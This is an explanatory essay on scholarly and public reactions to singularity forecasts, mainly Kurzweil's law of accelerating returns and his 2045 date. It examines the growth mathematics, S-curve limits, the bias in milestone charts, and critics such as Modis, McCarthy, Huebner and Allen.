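# How scientists, health officials and governments have received forecasts of exponential technological progress and a singularity

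## What the forecasts claim

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point after which technological change becomes too fast or too deep for people to foresee or control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its modern form in 1983 and 1993. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has since made it widely known through a series of books, and he predicts it will happen in 2045. Most forecasters start from a measured trend, such as the steep fall over decades in the price of computing or the cost of reading DNA, and extend it into the future. Scientists, health officials and governments have reacted to these forecasts in very different ways, and part of their disagreement comes from confusing several kinds of growth and several meanings of the word "singularity".

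### Exponential growth and its alternatives

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage in each unit of time. Its size at time t is x(t) = x₀·e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting amount, r is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.693 / r, whatever the size of the quantity. Something that grows at 7 per cent a year doubles about every ten years and increases about a thousandfold in a century.

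Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln x = ln x₀ + rt, a straight line with slope r. Forecasters therefore like to use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and any bend means the growth rate has changed.

On linear axes, the same data stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, calls the apparent bend the "knee of the curve" and argues that technology was just then reaching it. But an exponential curve has the same shape at every point, because moving along it by one doubling time has the same effect as doubling the vertical scale. The place where it seems to turn upward therefore depends on the scale of the axes.

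An exponential also stays finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth, by contrast, passes every limit as time t approaches a fixed date T. Its formula is x(t) = C/(T − t), where C is a constant, so x grows as the divisor shrinks to zero. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before T. The table shows two quantities that both start at 5 and reach 10 after ten years.

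| Year | Exponential, doubling every 10 years | Hyperbolic, 100/(20 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 14.1 | 20 |
| 17.5 | 16.8 | 40 |
| 19 | 18.7 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | infinite |

A quantity grows hyperbolically when doubling it more than doubles the speed at which it grows. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) explains that if knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ, it grows exponentially when φ equals 1 and becomes infinite at a finite date when φ is greater than 1. In an example Sandberg takes from the economist Michael Kremer, people live at subsistence level, so population expands to whatever number the available technology can feed, and technology improves in proportion to both its present level and the number of people. Together these assumptions make population grow in proportion to the square of its own size, so that it reaches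 infinity at a finite date. Nobody expects that to happen, but Sandberg argues that such a model can still describe a stretch of history well and then stop applying as the date approaches, when some factor it omits becomes dominant.

Forecasts of exponential growth often leave out an upper limit. The logistic equation, X′ = r(K − X)X, describes growth towards a limit K. While X is small compared with K, growth is almost exactly exponential. It is fastest when X reaches half of K, then slows and levels off, forming an S-curve. Forecasters often have trouble with S-curves because early measurements look much the same as those of an exponential with no limit.

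Moore's law is the most famous series of this kind. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to about every two years. The law describes one industry's product, and no physical principle requires it to continue. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, agreed that Moore's law is an S-curve and expected it to end by 2019. He made the broader claim, which he called the "law of accelerating returns", that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off, so that progress as a whole stays exponential.

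### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so it cannot by itself give a date for a singularity. A forecaster who names a year must either assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, or choose a threshold, and Kurzweil considered both options.

Kurzweil sets out the mathematics in "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", an appendix to his 2005 book. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt is proportional to W, so W grows exponentially. He adds that spending on computing is also growing exponentially, and multiplies the rate by that spending. This makes the growth double exponential, meaning that the logarithm of W grows exponentially and the line on a logarithmic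 chart curves upward. As evidence, he had plotted 49 twentieth-century calculating machines in his 2001 essay. In that plot, the computing speed that a dollar buys doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966 and every year by the end of the century.

A double exponential grows very fast, but it too stays finite at every date. The appendix also shows that a slightly different assumption, dW/dt = W², would produce a true mathematical singularity. Kurzweil rejects that assumption because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the double exponential fits the data.

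That leaves the threshold. "I set the date", Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, says of 2045, and he explains that the machine intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the arithmetic from the book:

- All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
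- In the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. One year's new hardware will then roughly equal all human brains.
- By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and one year's new hardware will exceed all human brains a billion times over.

Kurzweil does not date the singularity to the early 2030s, when he expects machines to equal the whole of humanity, because he thinks they would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why these machines would not cause a profound disruption if machines a billion times stronger would. The objection is fair, since the choice of threshold moves the date by more than a decade. The trend line also leaves the date uncertain. In the appendix, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second in about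 2049, which is later than the mid-2040s. The year 2045 is best read as an estimate that combines an extrapolated trend with Kurzweil's judgement of how much computing would be enough.

### From Henry Adams to Kurzweil

The habit of extending a growth curve until it seems to break is older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal output doubled. By 1909 he had extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Regular doubling alone cannot produce such a line, as the formula above shows.

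The word "singularity" came into the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. To von Neumann it seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam described this in one sentence and did not say when or how the singularity would happen.

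In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention they need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

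Vinge combined Good's mechanism with von Neumann's word, "singularity". He lists a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first "fling at the Singularity" in print (*Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*). In the influential version, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if that intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his dates mainly on the steady trend in hardware improvement. He also thought that no government could stop the process, because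 every advance in automation brings a military or economic advantage that somebody will want.

Vinge was less certain than later retellings suggest. He wrote that if he was wrong, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would then have very powerful machines, but none would ever become conscious.

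Kurzweil had described machines more intelligent than people in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). His 2001 essay centred on a general acceleration going back to the origin of life. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century should bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. (Doubling every ten years gives closer to 15,000, a minor difference for such a rough estimate.) He also forecast in the essay that human beings would merge with their machines, and in the 2005 book he added the date of 2045. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he keeps that date and says that events are on schedule.

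### What the word means

Sandberg collected nine definitions of "singularity" from the literature and found that they fall into three main groups.

One claim, accelerating change, is that technology grows exponentially or faster and that the economy and society change with it. Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. A second is the intelligence explosion, Good's runaway sequence of machines that design better machines. A third is a horizon of prediction, beyond which people today cannot say anything useful because events move too fast or because minds greater than ours direct them. Vinge wrote of a point where "our models must be discarded", though he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He remarked that von Neumann seemed to have only normal progress in mind.

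These meanings are easy to confuse, but evidence for one gives little support to the others. An intelligence explosion could begin with a single machine while nothing else was speeding up. Sandberg describes a takeover without any acceleration, in which machine ability rises in a straight line from a very low level while human ability stays constant. Observers notice little until the machines pass through the narrow range of human ability and exceed it. Accelerating change could also continue for a century without any machine redesigning itself.

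The idea of accelerating change conflicts with the idea of a prediction horizon. Anyone who reads the price of computing in 2049 off a chart is claiming to see far ahead, which the horizon is supposed to make impossible. Kurzweil responds by treating the horizon as less absolute. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he told the writer Kevin Kelly that his own metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, past which it is difficult to see, and not to a point of infinity. In his 2024 book he adds that people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt as the change comes. On that account, the singularity is a rupture only for an outside observer with an unenhanced brain. This makes the idea more coherent but much less like Vinge's.

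### What it takes to accept a forecast

Someone may accept only that the trend measured in one of these forecasts is real, or also that it will continue, or even that it will lead to a singularity. Each further claim needs additional evidence.

Computing prices show how wide the first gap can be. Kurzweil reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote his 2024 book as it did in 2005. This well-documented improvement amounts to a doubling every sixteen or seventeen months. In 2005, however, Kurzweil had described information technology as doubling in power about every year, by price-performance and other measures. The exponential trend continued, but eighteen yearly doublings would have multiplied computing per dollar by more than 250,000, over twenty times the reported increase.

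A singularity requires more than a continuation of the trend in computing. Cheap computing has to lead to machine intelligence, and that intelligence has to transform everything else. Kurzweil himself called hardware a necessary but not sufficient condition. Fisher and Severini report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom names two separate conditions for a future beyond the human one, that present trends continue and that superintelligence is technically possible. He thinks both are likely but not certain. A health agency that budgets for cheaper DNA sequencing over the next five years accepts that the trend is real and will last that long, but it doesn't need a view on whether machines will be more intelligent than humans in 2045.

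## Whether technology as a whole grows exponentially

Kurzweil's argument for the law of accelerating returns has four premises:

- Each technology improves along an S-curve.
- When one technology nears its limit, a new one takes over.
- Taken together, the successive S-curves trace out exponential growth, or something faster.
- The same pattern holds across information technologies, and it goes back through human history to the beginning of life.

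Everyone in this debate agrees that progress in individual technologies levels off, but they disagree about what happens next and about whether the long history of life and technology shows the acceleration that Kurzweil sees.

### How an S-curve hides its ceiling

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000, while an exponential starts at the same value and at first grows at almost the same rate. When the exponential has reached E, the logistic curve has reached 1,000E/(999 + E).

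| Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 909 | 91% |

At the first reading, the exponential and logistic curves differ by about 1 per cent, which is less than the error in most historical data. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 would be at 9.99 then instead of 9.91, so even a critic who is certain that a ceiling exists can learn almost nothing about its height from early measurements. By the time the difference between exponential and logistic growth is obvious, the quantity has already covered a good part of the distance to its limit, so decades of steady doubling cannot prove that a trend has no ceiling.

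In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) tried to estimate how close technological trends are to their ceiling. He calculates that an exponential runs 15 per cent above the matching S-curve once the S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, and he thinks nobody could confuse the two beyond that point. He also assumes that a growth process cannot seriously affect society until it has completed at least a tenth of its course. From this he infers that trends at the "knee of the curve", where Kurzweil placed technology in 2005, had already covered roughly 7 to 13 per cent of the way and could grow at most about fourteenfold from there.

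Modis offers US oil production as an example. An exponential curve fits cumulative production well from 1859 to 1951 and increasingly badly afterwards. In the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport, cumulative production was 7 per cent of his estimated ceiling.

The rule about a tenth is the weak part of this argument. It does not follow from the logistic equation, and a technology with a very high ceiling could transform society while still at 1 per cent of that ceiling. Modis applied his limit to every trend supposed to contribute to a singularity by mid-century. Computing per dollar, the most important of these trends, has improved more than ten-thousandfold since 2005 by Kurzweil's figures. Even if those figures were badly wrong, the improvement would still be far above Modis's limit of fourteenfold.

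The choice of period can also change the answer. Modis fits an S-curve to world population between 1900 and 2009, and it levels off during this century. His fit to the past two thousand years gives a far higher ceiling, which humanity would not reach until about 2700, and he puts the uncertainty in that ceiling at up to 75 per cent.

Modis's analysis of the US economy has a similar limitation. Kurzweil had plotted the economy's growth as an exponential and pointed to a close correlation. Modis finds that a logistic curve fits much better, with a chi-square (a measure of mismatch with the data) of 1,112, compared with 3,250 for the exponential. A logistic curve has one more adjustable number than an exponential, so it can always fit at least as well. The difference is large enough to count against a plain exponential, but it does not establish where the economy would stop growing.

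### What happens when a technology reaches its limit

Computing is the best case for Kurzweil's claim that a new technology arrives in time to replace one that is reaching its limits. Engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and computing per dollar kept increasing through all four changes. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to come next and listed optical, DNA and quantum computing among the other candidates.

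He also answers the objection that every growing population runs out of resources, as rabbits did after they spread through Australia. He argues that technological growth produces many of the resources it depends on, because each generation of tools helps engineers design the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep creating new possibilities. He accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but does not expect this limit to matter before the twenty-second century.

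Other technologies have reached a limit and stayed there. Concorde began carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound in 1976 and stopped in 2003, and no faster airliner has replaced it. Engineers could probably build one, but airlines have not found a market for it. Modis expects something similar in computing. He points out that drivers no longer demand ever faster cars and nobody asks for thinner pocket calculators, so people may stop wanting more computing power long before physics prevents them from having it. Kurzweil's supporters can reasonably answer that aircraft are not an information technology, but this narrows the claim from technology as a whole to one part of it.

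An unbroken succession of technologies, each following an S-curve, does not necessarily produce exponential growth. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years and the first reaches a performance of 10. If each successor multiplies performance by ten, the sequence is 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which is exponential. If each adds 10, the sequence is 10, 20, 30 and so on, which is linear. If each adds half as much as the one before, the sequence is 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, and it never passes 20.

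Kurzweil argues that each new technology should multiply what came before because better tools speed up the making of still better ones and because success attracts more money. The main objection to the claim about tools is the "complexity brake", Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's idea that understanding a natural system gets harder the more people learn about it.

Modis argues that a series of S-curves usually sits inside a larger S-curve, which he calls the envelope. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Both totals eventually levelled off. These cases show that an envelope can have a ceiling, but the number of stable elements and the size of Italy are both limited. The two men disagree about whether technology as a whole has a comparable limit.

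Kurzweil and Modis also draw opposite conclusions from the shrinking time between new technologies. Kurzweil takes it as a sign of acceleration. In Modis's model, the smaller S-curves last longest around the middle of the larger one that envelops them and become shorter as it fills up. If the products in a warehouse change three times as often as they used to, he calculates that the technology behind them is about 87 per cent exhausted. Among Microsoft's operating systems, he found that Windows XP had the longest life, Vista lasted 57 per cent as long and Windows 7 was on course for 53 per cent. From this he estimated that Windows technology was 69 to 80 per cent exhausted by 2012. Shorter product lives fit both theories, so they can't be used to choose between them.

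According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil maintains that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. If so, the data both men use are poorly suited to settling the dispute.

### Whether the fastest technologies are typical

Kurzweil applies the law to all technology, but says it can be measured most precisely in information technologies. His essay charts the number of computers on the internet, the capacity of magnetic storage and the falling cost of DNA sequencing. He reports that the power of wireless communication doubles every ten or eleven months, and that the working parts of machines shrink by a factor of about 5.6 in each dimension every decade. Some of these trends depend little on Moore's law. Magnetic storage, for instance, also depends on mechanical and electromagnetic advances.

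Kurzweil's charts are good evidence that several technologies improved exponentially for a time. They are weaker evidence about technology in general, because he chose the examples, and rapidly improving technologies make better illustrations. A fair test needs a measure chosen without looking for rapid growth, such as the number of inventions or their effect on daily life.

In the talk published as Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said that the whole twentieth century had seen as much change as about 25 years would bring at the current pace (he put it at twenty years in his 2005 book). John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied on the same website (Sawyer and McCarthy 2002, *Ray Kurzweil*). He expected machines to reach human level eventually, in five years or perhaps in five hundred. But he thought Kurzweil was wrong about acceleration,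 because progress that affects people's lives had been faster in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth.

McCarthy considered the inventions of the twentieth century, including antibiotics, television, mass air travel and the internet, important but somewhat less so than those of the nineteenth. At the start of the nineteenth century, he pointed out, crossing from the United States to the Pacific required the Lewis and Clark expedition, and by 1869 there was a railway. In 1815 soldiers fought the battle of New Orleans after the war had ended, because the news had not reached them, and by 1870 a telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic. The nineteenth century also brought anaesthesia, the germ theory of disease and electric light in the home. As a test, he suggested doing without the products of one century or the other for a month, and he thought giving up the nineteenth century's would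 be much harder.

The test favours older inventions, because giving up electricity for a month also means giving up the computer. It also doesn't measure technical performance, which can double many times without changing daily life much. McCarthy's examples are still evidence against Kurzweil's broader statement that the first twenty years of the twentieth century saw more advancement than all of the nineteenth. Kurzweil gives no unit for checking that comparison.

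In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, measured technological progress in innovations per person per year, using about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year for every billion people, roughly the same as in 1600. US patents per inhabitant peaked in 1915. Huebner concluded that technology had already covered 85 per cent of the distance to an economic limit and would reach 95 per cent in 2038.

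Kurzweil replied that the list of innovations was arbitrary and did not measure innovation. The futurist John Smart argued, in the journal that published Huebner's paper, that more and more innovation happens inside machines, where people compiling a history are unlikely to notice it. A history written in 2004 may also omit recent inventions whose importance was not yet clear.

Huebner also divided his count by population, whereas Kurzweil's law is about the total. About 550 million people were alive in 1600, so seven innovations per billion people means about four a year. With 6.5 billion people in 2005, the same rate means about 45. Huebner's count is therefore compatible with faster progress overall. But although the total grew more than tenfold, that is fewer than four doublings in four centuries, much slower than the growth Kurzweil describes for recent times.

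### The plot of historical milestones

Nobody measured technology for most of its history, so for earlier periods Kurzweil relies on lists of important events. A chart in his 2005 book plots events from the origin of life to the personal computer. Its logarithmic axes show how long ago each event happened and how much time passed before the next one. The points fall close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Kurzweil takes this as evidence that evolution and technology belong to one continuously accelerating process.

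Such a line can arise from just three events, which are 1,000, 100 and 10 years old. The gap after the oldest event is 900 years and the gap after the next is 90, so each gap is nine-tenths of the event's age, and the points lie on a straight line. Someone drawing the chart in 2000 would use events from 1000, 1900 and 1990, while someone drawing it in 1800 would get the same line from events in 800, 1700 and 1790. Both would believe they were living at the end of a long acceleration, even though the list made in 2000 leaves out the events of 1700 and 1790.

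Forgetting older inventions can produce this result by itself. Suppose one important invention appeared every year for a thousand years. A complete list would show a gap of one year at every age, and the points would form a horizontal line. Now suppose the person making the list remembers only ten inventions from between 10 and 100 years ago and another ten from between 100 and 1,000 years ago. The average gap is about nine years in the recent period and about ninety in the older one. The line slopes as it does in Kurzweil's chart, even though the pace of invention never changed.

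Hardly anyone doubts that technology changes faster today than in the Stone Age. But a straight line on this kind of chart is weak evidence for a particular rate of acceleration, and the chart would look much the same if it were drawn in any other century.

Kevin Drum, a blogger who agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book appeared. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly took up the point in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium), arguing that the line would have pointed to an imminent singularity whenever somebody drew it, including in 1800, when radio was invented and when the first cities appeared.

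Kurzweil replied to both men that nobody can extend a line on this kind of chart, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot continue into the future. He told Drum that a forecaster can extend a trend only on a chart with an ordinary time axis, and only after checking that the trend will not run into a limit. The book included such a chart, which showed how quickly the public adopted inventions from the telephone to the mobile phone. He also told Kelly that the milestone plots are meant only to show that acceleration has taken place.

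This answers Drum well, and it means the milestone plot does not support a date such as 2045. But it does not address the problem of memory, which also affects the evidence for past acceleration.

Kurzweil answers the charge that he picked convenient events by saying that the same pattern appears in fifteen different lists, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Combining lists reduces the effect of one person's taste, but it cannot remove a bias that all the lists share, and people living in modern times compiled all of them.

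The lists came from Modis, who had collected them for his own research and acknowledges their faults. Only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One arrived without dates, so Modis supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century with dates. Modis grouped the 302 events into 28 main milestones, ending with the internet together with the sequencing of the human genome. In an afterthought, he asks whether the crowding of recent milestones might be "simply a matter of perception". An acquaintance had told him to add Facebook, and he wondered whether anybody would remember it in a thousand years.

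Before raising that doubt, Modis had used the milestones to test the two curves. He assumed that all 28 were equally important and that the change each one brought was inversely proportional to the time until the next. He then extended both an exponential and a logistic curve into the future:

| Next milestones | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
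| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

If the exponential fit were right, milestones would have come every six days by 2022, and change would have become infinite less than a year later. Neither happened. The logistic fit has done better, but recent artificial intelligence, an obvious candidate for the 29th milestone, arrived about a decade early. Modis's logistic curve also implies that the fastest change in the history of the universe came in the mid-1990s and, by symmetry, that the universe will end in about 15 billion years. These implications make the curve a weak basis for predicting the next fifty years.

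Biologists can measure part of evolution without choosing memorable events. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) estimated how much functional, non-repeated DNA the major groups of organisms carry, plotted it against when each group appeared, and found that it doubled about every 376 million years. They could not use total DNA because some single-celled organisms have far more of it than humans do.

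Extended backwards, the line reaches a single pair of DNA letters 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. The Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, so Sharov and Gordon conclude that life began elsewhere. A more cautious reader might conclude that early evolution was faster and that the line should not be extended so far back. Sharov and Gordon acknowledge that biologists disagree about how steady the pace of evolution has been. Even if the line is right, it describes DNA, so joining it to a chart of computer performance changes the quantity being measured halfway through.

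Forrest Sawyer, a journalist who responded alongside McCarthy, objected to treating evolution as a process that leads towards intelligence. He argued that bacteria and viruses are at least as successful as humans by most biological standards, and that it is too early to know whether primate intelligence will last.

### Extending the rate of progress

Kurzweil's estimate that the pace of progress doubles every decade also leads to predictions with dates. In 2005 he estimated that the achievements of the twentieth century equaled about twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000. He predicted that the world would make the same amount of progress by 2014, and again in the seven years after that.

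In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an online appendix to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess continues the halving series from fourteen and seven years to three and a half, then one and three-quarters. By the fifteenth step, less than thirty years after the start, as much technological change as in the whole twentieth century would have to happen in about eight hours. Bess calls this absurd and compares it with a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles very quickly until it uses up its fuel or blows the fuel apart.

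The calculation is right for the series that Bess uses, but that series describes hyperbolic growth. Its terms add up to 28 years, so progress would become infinite in 2028. If the pace instead doubles every decade, t years produce (10/ln 2)(2^(t/10) − 1) years of progress at the original pace. The first twenty years' worth takes about 12.5 years, and the next three blocks of twenty take about 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The fifteenth block takes about eleven months and ends in 2044. Kurzweil's rule does not require the time to halve at every step, though his rounded figures of fourteen and seven years make that easy to assume.

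A more serious problem with his prediction is that its first two dates have passed. He predicted that by 2021 the world would have made twice as much progress since 2000 as it did in the whole twentieth century. Smartphones, gene editing and machine learning are major achievements, but it is difficult to find a measure of technology as a whole by which they amount to twice the progress of a century that included antibiotics, aviation, nuclear power and the computer. Kurzweil could point to computing per dollar, but that measures only one technology.

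Bess also thinks Kurzweil gives too little weight to disaster. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, which could have ended most technological trends at once, whatever stage of their S-curves they had reached.

### What the critics have to prove

Some forecasts based on S-curves have been accurate. When some people feared that AIDS threatened human survival, Modis used figures up to 1988 to predict that it would level off at about 2.3 per cent of all deaths in the United States. Data up to 1995 followed his curve closely, and AIDS deaths then declined. He credits a natural tendency of society to restrain dangerous trends, even without effective medicine, but the fit alone cannot show that such a tendency exists.

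Modis's forecast for the internet was much less successful. In 2005 he estimated that the share of Americans who used it would level off at about 72 per cent, and in 2012 he wrote that it had already reached that ceiling. Fisher and Severini put the figure at around 92 per cent and still rising, though they note that Modis had described his estimate as notional.

They argue that people who fit S-curves to history deserve the same scrutiny as Kurzweil. A logistic curve suits an animal population with a limited food supply, or a percentage that cannot exceed 100. The history of technology has no such obvious maximum, so a forecaster who fits an S-curve to it assumes from the start that growth will level off. Even for the internet, where the share was known to have a maximum of 100 per cent, the fitted ceiling was about twenty points too low.

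A critic who predicts that technology will level off before 2045 needs independent evidence of what will stop its growth, and Kurzweil needs evidence that new technologies will keep arriving and multiplying earlier gains. The view that past growth leaves both outcomes open is much easier to defend.

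## Whether faster tools bring faster results

Biologists and neuroscientists most often object that a technology can improve exponentially for decades without the results of research improving at the same pace. They argue that computing power and data are only inputs to research, while a singularity depends on outcomes, such as an understanding of the brain. William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation said in 2010, "We are not seeing exponential results from the exponential gains in computing power" (quoted in HuffPost's *Hogwash About the Singularity Is Here*).

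Suppose an input doubles every year. If the outcome is proportional to the input, it doubles every year too. If the outcome grows as the tenth root of the input, the input has to double ten times for the outcome to double once, so the outcome still grows exponentially but doubles only every ten years. If each doubling of the input adds a fixed amount to the outcome, the outcome rises in a straight line. A chart of the input alone cannot show which of these relationships holds.

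### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who had also founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known version of the objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for MIT Technology Review in October 2011. Wladawsky-Berger (2015) quotes much of their argument, which has five steps:

1. Kurzweil's forecast relies on a constant supply of more powerful computers. But running existing software faster will not produce superhuman intelligence, so somebody also has to write much smarter software.
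2. Programmers could get that software by copying the design of the brain or by inventing a new kind of intelligence.
3. To copy the brain, they would have to know how billions of neurons interact and change to produce thought, as well as how the brain is built.
4. The complexity brake slows the growth of this knowledge. Each deeper level of a natural system requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, and scientists often have to revise what they thought they knew.
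5. The same brake slows the invention of a new kind of intelligence, because AI researchers have barely begun to explain what makes human thought flexible.

Allen and Greaves did not think the brake would last forever, since the brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys the laws of physics. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near. In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they added that major discoveries in fields such as neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research come irregularly, not when people predict them.

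AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* points out that Allen's article gives no measurements of progress in brain science or AI. Knowing only that progress is slow and that much remains to be done isn't enough to tell whether the singularity will arrive by 2045. Discoveries can also get harder without coming more slowly. If each one takes twice as much work as the last but twice as many people are working on it, the rate of discovery stays the same.

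Later developments have weakened the fifth step. Allen and Greaves described a field that built narrow expert systems and then tried, mostly without success, to combine them into something general. Developers of large language models did nearly the opposite, training one system on an enormous range of text without first working out a theory of cognition. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that such systems had solved open problems in mathematics by September 2026. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon anticipated this weakness within days of the original article, arguing in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He had brain scanning in mind, which did not produce the successful systems, but he was right that engineers could make great progress without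 a theory of the mind.

The brake is then a claim only about natural science. It still matters for forecasts about medicine, because an AI system that proves theorems doesn't make a neuron or a tumour any simpler.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied a week later in the same magazine with *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only the 2001 essay. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints the main points of his reply.

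Allen and Greaves had said that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil compared it with the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but physicists can predict the behaviour of the whole gas precisely. He argued that individual research projects are similarly unpredictable, while the overall price and performance of a technology follow a smooth path. The comparison shows how irregular work can produce a regular trend, but a gas contains vastly more particles than there are research projects, and research projects, unlike molecules, depend on funding. Kurzweil's examples of smooth paths are also measures of price and capacity, which in this dispute are inputs to research rather than its results.

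He had better evidence on software. He cited a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers about a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in that 43-millionfold improvement, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. Software can therefore improve at least as fast as hardware. But planning problems have an exact definition and a correct answer, so progress on them is much easier to achieve and measure than progress in understanding thought.

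Kurzweil uses the size of the genome to argue that understanding the brain is a much smaller task than Allen and Greaves suggested. The human genome has about three billion DNA letters, each carrying two bits, so it holds about 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimates that the design information for the brain takes up only tens of millions of bytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to specify one by one, so he concludes that most of the brain's structure must consist of repeated patterns. He estimates that the cortex contains about a billion pattern recognisers. On this view, researchers have to understand only a limited number of designs and how they connect.

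The biologist P. Z. Myers had attacked the same argument a year earlier. He objected that the genome is not a blueprint of the brain, because a brain develops through a long series of interactions between proteins, cells and their surroundings, and no one can work out those interactions from the DNA. After Kurzweil defended himself, Myers added in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010) that Kurzweil had given no reason for any particular date beyond exponential growth. Kurzweil's calculation limits how much information the genome can contribute, but not how difficult the result is to understand, since a computer program of a few lines can produce behaviour that mathematicians cannot predict without running it.

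Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He proposed studying how types of neurons and larger modules work and using the findings as ideas for AI. He added that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. Later events supported this point better than the rest of his reply.

### Objections from brain science

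In *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), the science journalist John Horgan focused on the neural code, the rules by which electrical pulses in neurons become perceptions, memories and decisions. He accepted that computers might soon match the brain's raw processing capacity, but neuroscientists had not worked out the code. Horgan thought there might be many such codes and that each person's brain might develop its own. If so, researchers could not interpret even a complete recording of a brain's activity without knowing that brain's code.

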